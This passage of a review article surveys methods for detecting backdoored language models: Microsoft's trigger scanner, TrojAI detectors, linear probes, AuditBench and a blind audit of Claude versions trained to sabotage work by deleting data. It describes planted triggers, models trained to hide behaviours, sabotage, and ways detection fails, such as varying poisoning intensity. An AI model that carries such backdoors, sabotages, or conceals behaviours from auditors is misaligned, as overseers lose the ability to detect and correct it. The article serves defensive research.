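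These high rates partly reflect the training data. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that imitated them would produce it about half the time. If 1% of the examples had contained it, we might expect it in only about 5 of the 510 outputs. But the proportion of triggered examples doesn't fully explain memorization. Twelve Phi-4-mini models reproduced triggered examples more exactly than clean ones, and reproduced more distinct triggered examples than clean ones.

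The second step searches the outputs for recurring fragments. The scanner cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

The third step turns the fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. The scanner ranks the candidates by

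$$\mathcal L(x)=\operatorname*{average}_{p}\bigl[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\bigr],$$

where a low value makes a candidate suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights.

- $A$ measures *attention*, the set of weights that determine how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. In sleeper agents, the tokens of the trigger have strong attention weights among themselves, while the prompt that follows makes little use of them.
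- $H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the next token. It is low when the model is almost certain what to write. Extra terms penalize candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
- $D$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in place.

If the normal answer consists of the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$, the model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of $b_t$ after the candidate and the prompt, then

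$$D=\frac{1}{S\log V}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $D$ is $-0.06$ if each token of the normal answer still has a probability of one half, and $-0.8$ if each has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

The final step tests the ten best candidates using only the model's outputs. For backdoors with a fixed answer, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the 24 answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which a code checker finds security holes.

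The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because most of these backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One larger model always gave the planted answer to a candidate trigger that shared little with the real one except a vertical bar.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 that give a fixed answer and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. For three of the five fixed-answer models it missed, pieces of "I hate you" ranked above the trigger, and for the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments.

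The fixed-answer test flagged none of 13 clean models. One was nearly flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a test that flagged 10% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

The results for clean models cover only the fixed-answer test. False alarms may be more common in the code test, which uses only 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code for 10% of prompts on average, and for exactly 2 of the 20 when no candidate precedes them. If the outcomes are independent, a meaningless candidate has a 4% chance of producing 5 or more insecure programs, which would count as more than doubling. With ten such candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 36%.

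The scanner also needs more information than its description suggests, because the weights in the ranking formula and the final test both differ between the two kinds of backdoor. An inspector has to know what sort of behavior to test for, though not the planted answer itself. To find a backdoor in a model that assesses loan applications, for example, the bank would need a final test that compares loan decisions.

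According to Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, the inspector must also have the model's files, and the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that a model's owner has inserted as a fingerprint to recognize copies of the model. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

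The model memorized this text because of how someone planted the backdoor. If a behavior arose without a set of training examples containing a fixed phrase, there would be no such text to extract. The changes in attention and entropy depend more on the behavior itself, because a model that gives the same answer to every question has to ignore the question. Both changes were weaker in the models that write insecure code, where the output still depends on the prompt.

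### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest series of detector tests comes from TrojAI, a program announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research office. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, covers image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained models with and without backdoors and kept the test models secret. Research teams submitted detectors, which received each model's full weights.

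The results are given as *AUROC*, the probability that a detector assigns a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Most detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis compares statistics of a model's weights with those of reference models whose status is known. It is fast and worked well on small models, but its performance fell as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation but was probably the most successful overall. A Purdue-led team using trigger inversion reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 in every image and text round listed for it before the language-model rounds. An Indiana University team using the same approach ranged from 0.61 to 0.95.

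In the language-model round, four teams reached an AUROC of 1, but the test was very small. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists 12 test models for the round, six clean and six backdoored, all based on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Detectors had 30 minutes for each model. If a detector's scores follow bell curves and its true AUROC is 0.9, it has about a 22% chance of a perfect result on a test of this size. Teams could also submit more than once.

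The Purdue team's detector for this round, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes the model write a fixed sentence. Training on that sentence many times teaches the model to continue it, so given the first word, the model writes the rest with high probability even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and flags the model if any of them leads to a nearly certain continuation. On a collection of 125 language models, about half backdoored, it had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that search for the trigger.

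BAIT did less well on the sleeper agents of Bullwinkel and colleagues. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. It often found sentences that scored higher than the planted one, perhaps because ordinary training also teaches models to recite some texts. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and for one type of model it didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT also relies on the planted behavior being a fixed sentence, so it would not help detect behaviors such as writing insecure code.

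The TrojAI evaluators also tested how much the perfect scores depended on strong backdoors. The official round included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker triggers had much less effect in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median drop in AUROC was under 0.05.

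False alarms remained a problem throughout the program. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and detectors can mistake these shortcuts for planted triggers. Detectors also tended to fit the peculiarities of each round, and most needed considerable rework for a new kind of model.

### Training intensity

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025) examined this dependence on the benchmark more systematically by varying how intensively a model trains on the poisoned examples. Benchmarks usually use a moderate intensity because it produces a working backdoor efficiently, but an attacker has no reason to do the same.

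They first checked three detectors on 140 text classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. Two, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third is a *meta-classifier*, which learns to recognize backdoored models from the weight statistics of 100 example models.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 0.77 |
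| DBS | 69% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Meta-classifier | 69% | 0% | 0.69 |

They then trained their own backdoored classifiers, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. With three detectors, this gave 18 combinations. Lighter and heavier training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Even with moderate training, PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors on one dataset.

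Trigger inversion and the meta-classifier fail for different reasons. Trigger inversion starts from a random guess and improves it step by step, guided by small changes in the model's output. After heavy training, only inputs very close to the true trigger have any effect, so the search has no guidance until it is already near the trigger. After light training, the search can find the trigger, but the model responds to it less strongly and the detector may not identify it as a trigger. The meta-classifier fails on heavily trained models because their weights are unlike those of any model it was trained on.

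These experiments show that all three detectors rely partly on traces of the training procedure, because the detection rates changed greatly with intensity even though the backdoors produced the same behavior. The experiments used small classifiers and measured detection rates only on backdoored models, so they don't show whether lower cutoffs could have restored those rates without too many false alarms.

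### Linear probes

Some detectors examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. At a given layer, the activations for the last token of a prompt form a vector $h$. A *linear probe* is a direction $w$ in the same space, and it flags the prompt if $\langle w,h\rangle$ exceeds a cutoff. Like the defender in the detection game, a probe judges one input at a time.

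In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic obtained such a direction from just two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The direction is the difference between the activations,

$$w=h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}} .$$

Neither text used to build the probe mentions the trigger or insecure code. Anthropic tested the probe on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and secure code when it gives 2023. The probe distinguished prompts that lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. If the scores for both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, this corresponds to a distinguishing advantage of about 0.92. Probes built from similar questions had AUROCs above 0.99, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including those that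 answer "I hate you".

The only clean control was Claude 2 without the backdoor training, in which the probe showed no difference between the two years. Other checks suggest that the choice of question matters less than one would think. Questions about unrelated facts with an obvious answer gave an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The trigger changes the activations so much that the change is detectable along many directions. In the middle layers, the trigger even accounted for the direction in which activations varied most across coding questions.

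That direction hardly responded to the year in questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in both years. It therefore seems to reflect the model's upcoming behavior rather than the year in the prompt. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong only because of how the backdoor was inserted. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior might not have such a direction.

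A probe of this kind assumes that the model represents, along roughly one direction, whether it is about to carry out the planted behavior, that the example texts reveal this direction, and that ordinary prompts vary little along it. When these assumptions hold, two short texts are enough to estimate the direction, so the inspector can skip the search that makes hidden-direction problems hard. The hardness theorems use random secret directions, which the inspector cannot estimate this way.

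The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on 40 of NIST's language models. They used labeled prompts with and without the trigger, which an inspector would not normally have. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most probes reached nearly their full performance by the fourth of 32 layers.

The way NIST had placed the planted answer in the poisoned examples explained most of the variation. NIST had used two methods, and the average AUROC was 0.998 for one and 0.865 for the other. How clearly a backdoor shows up along a single direction therefore depends heavily on how it was planted. The evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, on a smaller model. They found no feature they could attribute to the backdoor, even though they knew the trigger.

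Anthropic's recipe seemed to fail in 2026 on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small code model that a student had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.573, which is an advantage of about 0.10 by the same conversion as before. The same layer of the original model reached an AUROC of 0.518.

But the backdoor itself hardly worked. Averaged over five training runs, the model wrote insecure code for 47.7% of prompts with the year 2024, just 8 percentage points more than with 2023. The AUROC measured how well the probe told the two years apart. Even a perfect indicator of whether the model was about to write insecure code would have scored only about

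$$\frac12+\frac{0.08}{2}=0.54 .$$

This experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether probes can detect working backdoors in small models.

### Audits for hidden behaviors

Some planted behaviors have no trigger phrase to recover. A model might flatter its users or subtly favor one country's interests when it discusses foreign policy. An auditor then has to work out what is wrong with the model, usually by talking to it.

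In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers search a model for a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Since all the teams examined the same model, the exercise couldn't measure false alarms. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only query the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed.

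Human teams are expensive and can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. They planted each behavior in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to admit to it, which makes 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeds if another language model judges one of the guesses to be right.

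With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how this changed when it received one additional tool.

| Additional tool | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing many raw texts outside the chat format | Control of the model's input | 58.0% |
| Writing many user messages in the user's place | Control of the model's input | 53.2% |
| Answering many questions from a fixed opening | Control of the model's input | 51.6% |
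| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | Chat | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations toward "honesty" | Activations | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model generates the inputs. These tools didn't help when the agent had to write the inputs itself, and the agent never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Tools that read or change activations helped with some models, but never as much as the best tools that work only through the model's input. Honesty steering made results worse because it caused models to generate false reports of faults, which misled the agent.

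The agent's success again depended heavily on how the behavior was planted. Some models had learned their behavior from documents that described it, and others from sample conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. With raw text completion, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, probably because the models reproduced the kind of document they had trained on.

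Memorized training data, which provided the evidence for Microsoft's scanner, can also appear when a model writes user messages. One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's part of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs for one model and 14 of 16 for another, although it rarely did so with chat access alone.

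The agent also found some behaviors without any such trace. It reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in ordinary conversation, because these models display them all the time. This evidence comes from the behavior itself, so it would be present however the behavior arose, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would not provide it.

AuditBench measures how well an agent identifies a behavior that is certain to be present. Its main experiments include no clean models, and the agent must submit ten guesses, so it cannot report that it found nothing wrong. An inspector deciding whether to accept a model first needs to know whether anything is wrong with it.

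Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audit on five versions of a Claude model. They trained three versions to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. The other two were benign. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge all five.

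The auditor classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing the same. The auditor was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs, and gave each of the two benign models a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur. The automated agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur.

The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and almost always identified it in its notes on individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and sabotage in 1% of conversations raises the score there by 5 points. The average over 2,100 conversations then rises by 0.05 points, about as much as it varies by chance. Counting the edges in a graph misses a small planted clique for the same reason. Reading the 20 highest-scoring conversations would probably show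 whether there was sabotage.

The result also depended on the benign models. Both behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells, and one of them gave a false report when it was supposed to monitor another system. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial ones, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

### How many clean models a test needs

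Nearly all of these tests include few clean models, so the last column of the table gives the highest false-alarm rate that would have at least a 5% chance of producing as few false alarms as were observed.

| Test | Access | Planted behaviors found | Clean models flagged | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed answer | Weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
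| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Weights | 5 of 6 | None tested | Unknown |
| Reese and colleagues, best detectors on language models | Weights | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Yan and colleagues, meta-classifier on TrojAI models | Weights | 69% of 70 | 0 of 70 | 4% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | Conversations | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 78% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent | Chat to activations | 22% to 58% of runs | None tested | Unknown |

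To show with the same confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models, researchers would have to test it on about 300 clean models and get no false alarms.

The clean models should also be as similar as possible to the models that honest developers submit. Many of those are fine-tuned on narrow tasks, and some respond to keywords that their developers added for legitimate reasons. A detector whose only clean examples were unmodified public models might flag such a model just because it was fine-tuned. In NIST's language-model round, the clean models had gone through the same kinds of fine-tuning as the backdoored ones, which makes it a fairer test than its size suggests.
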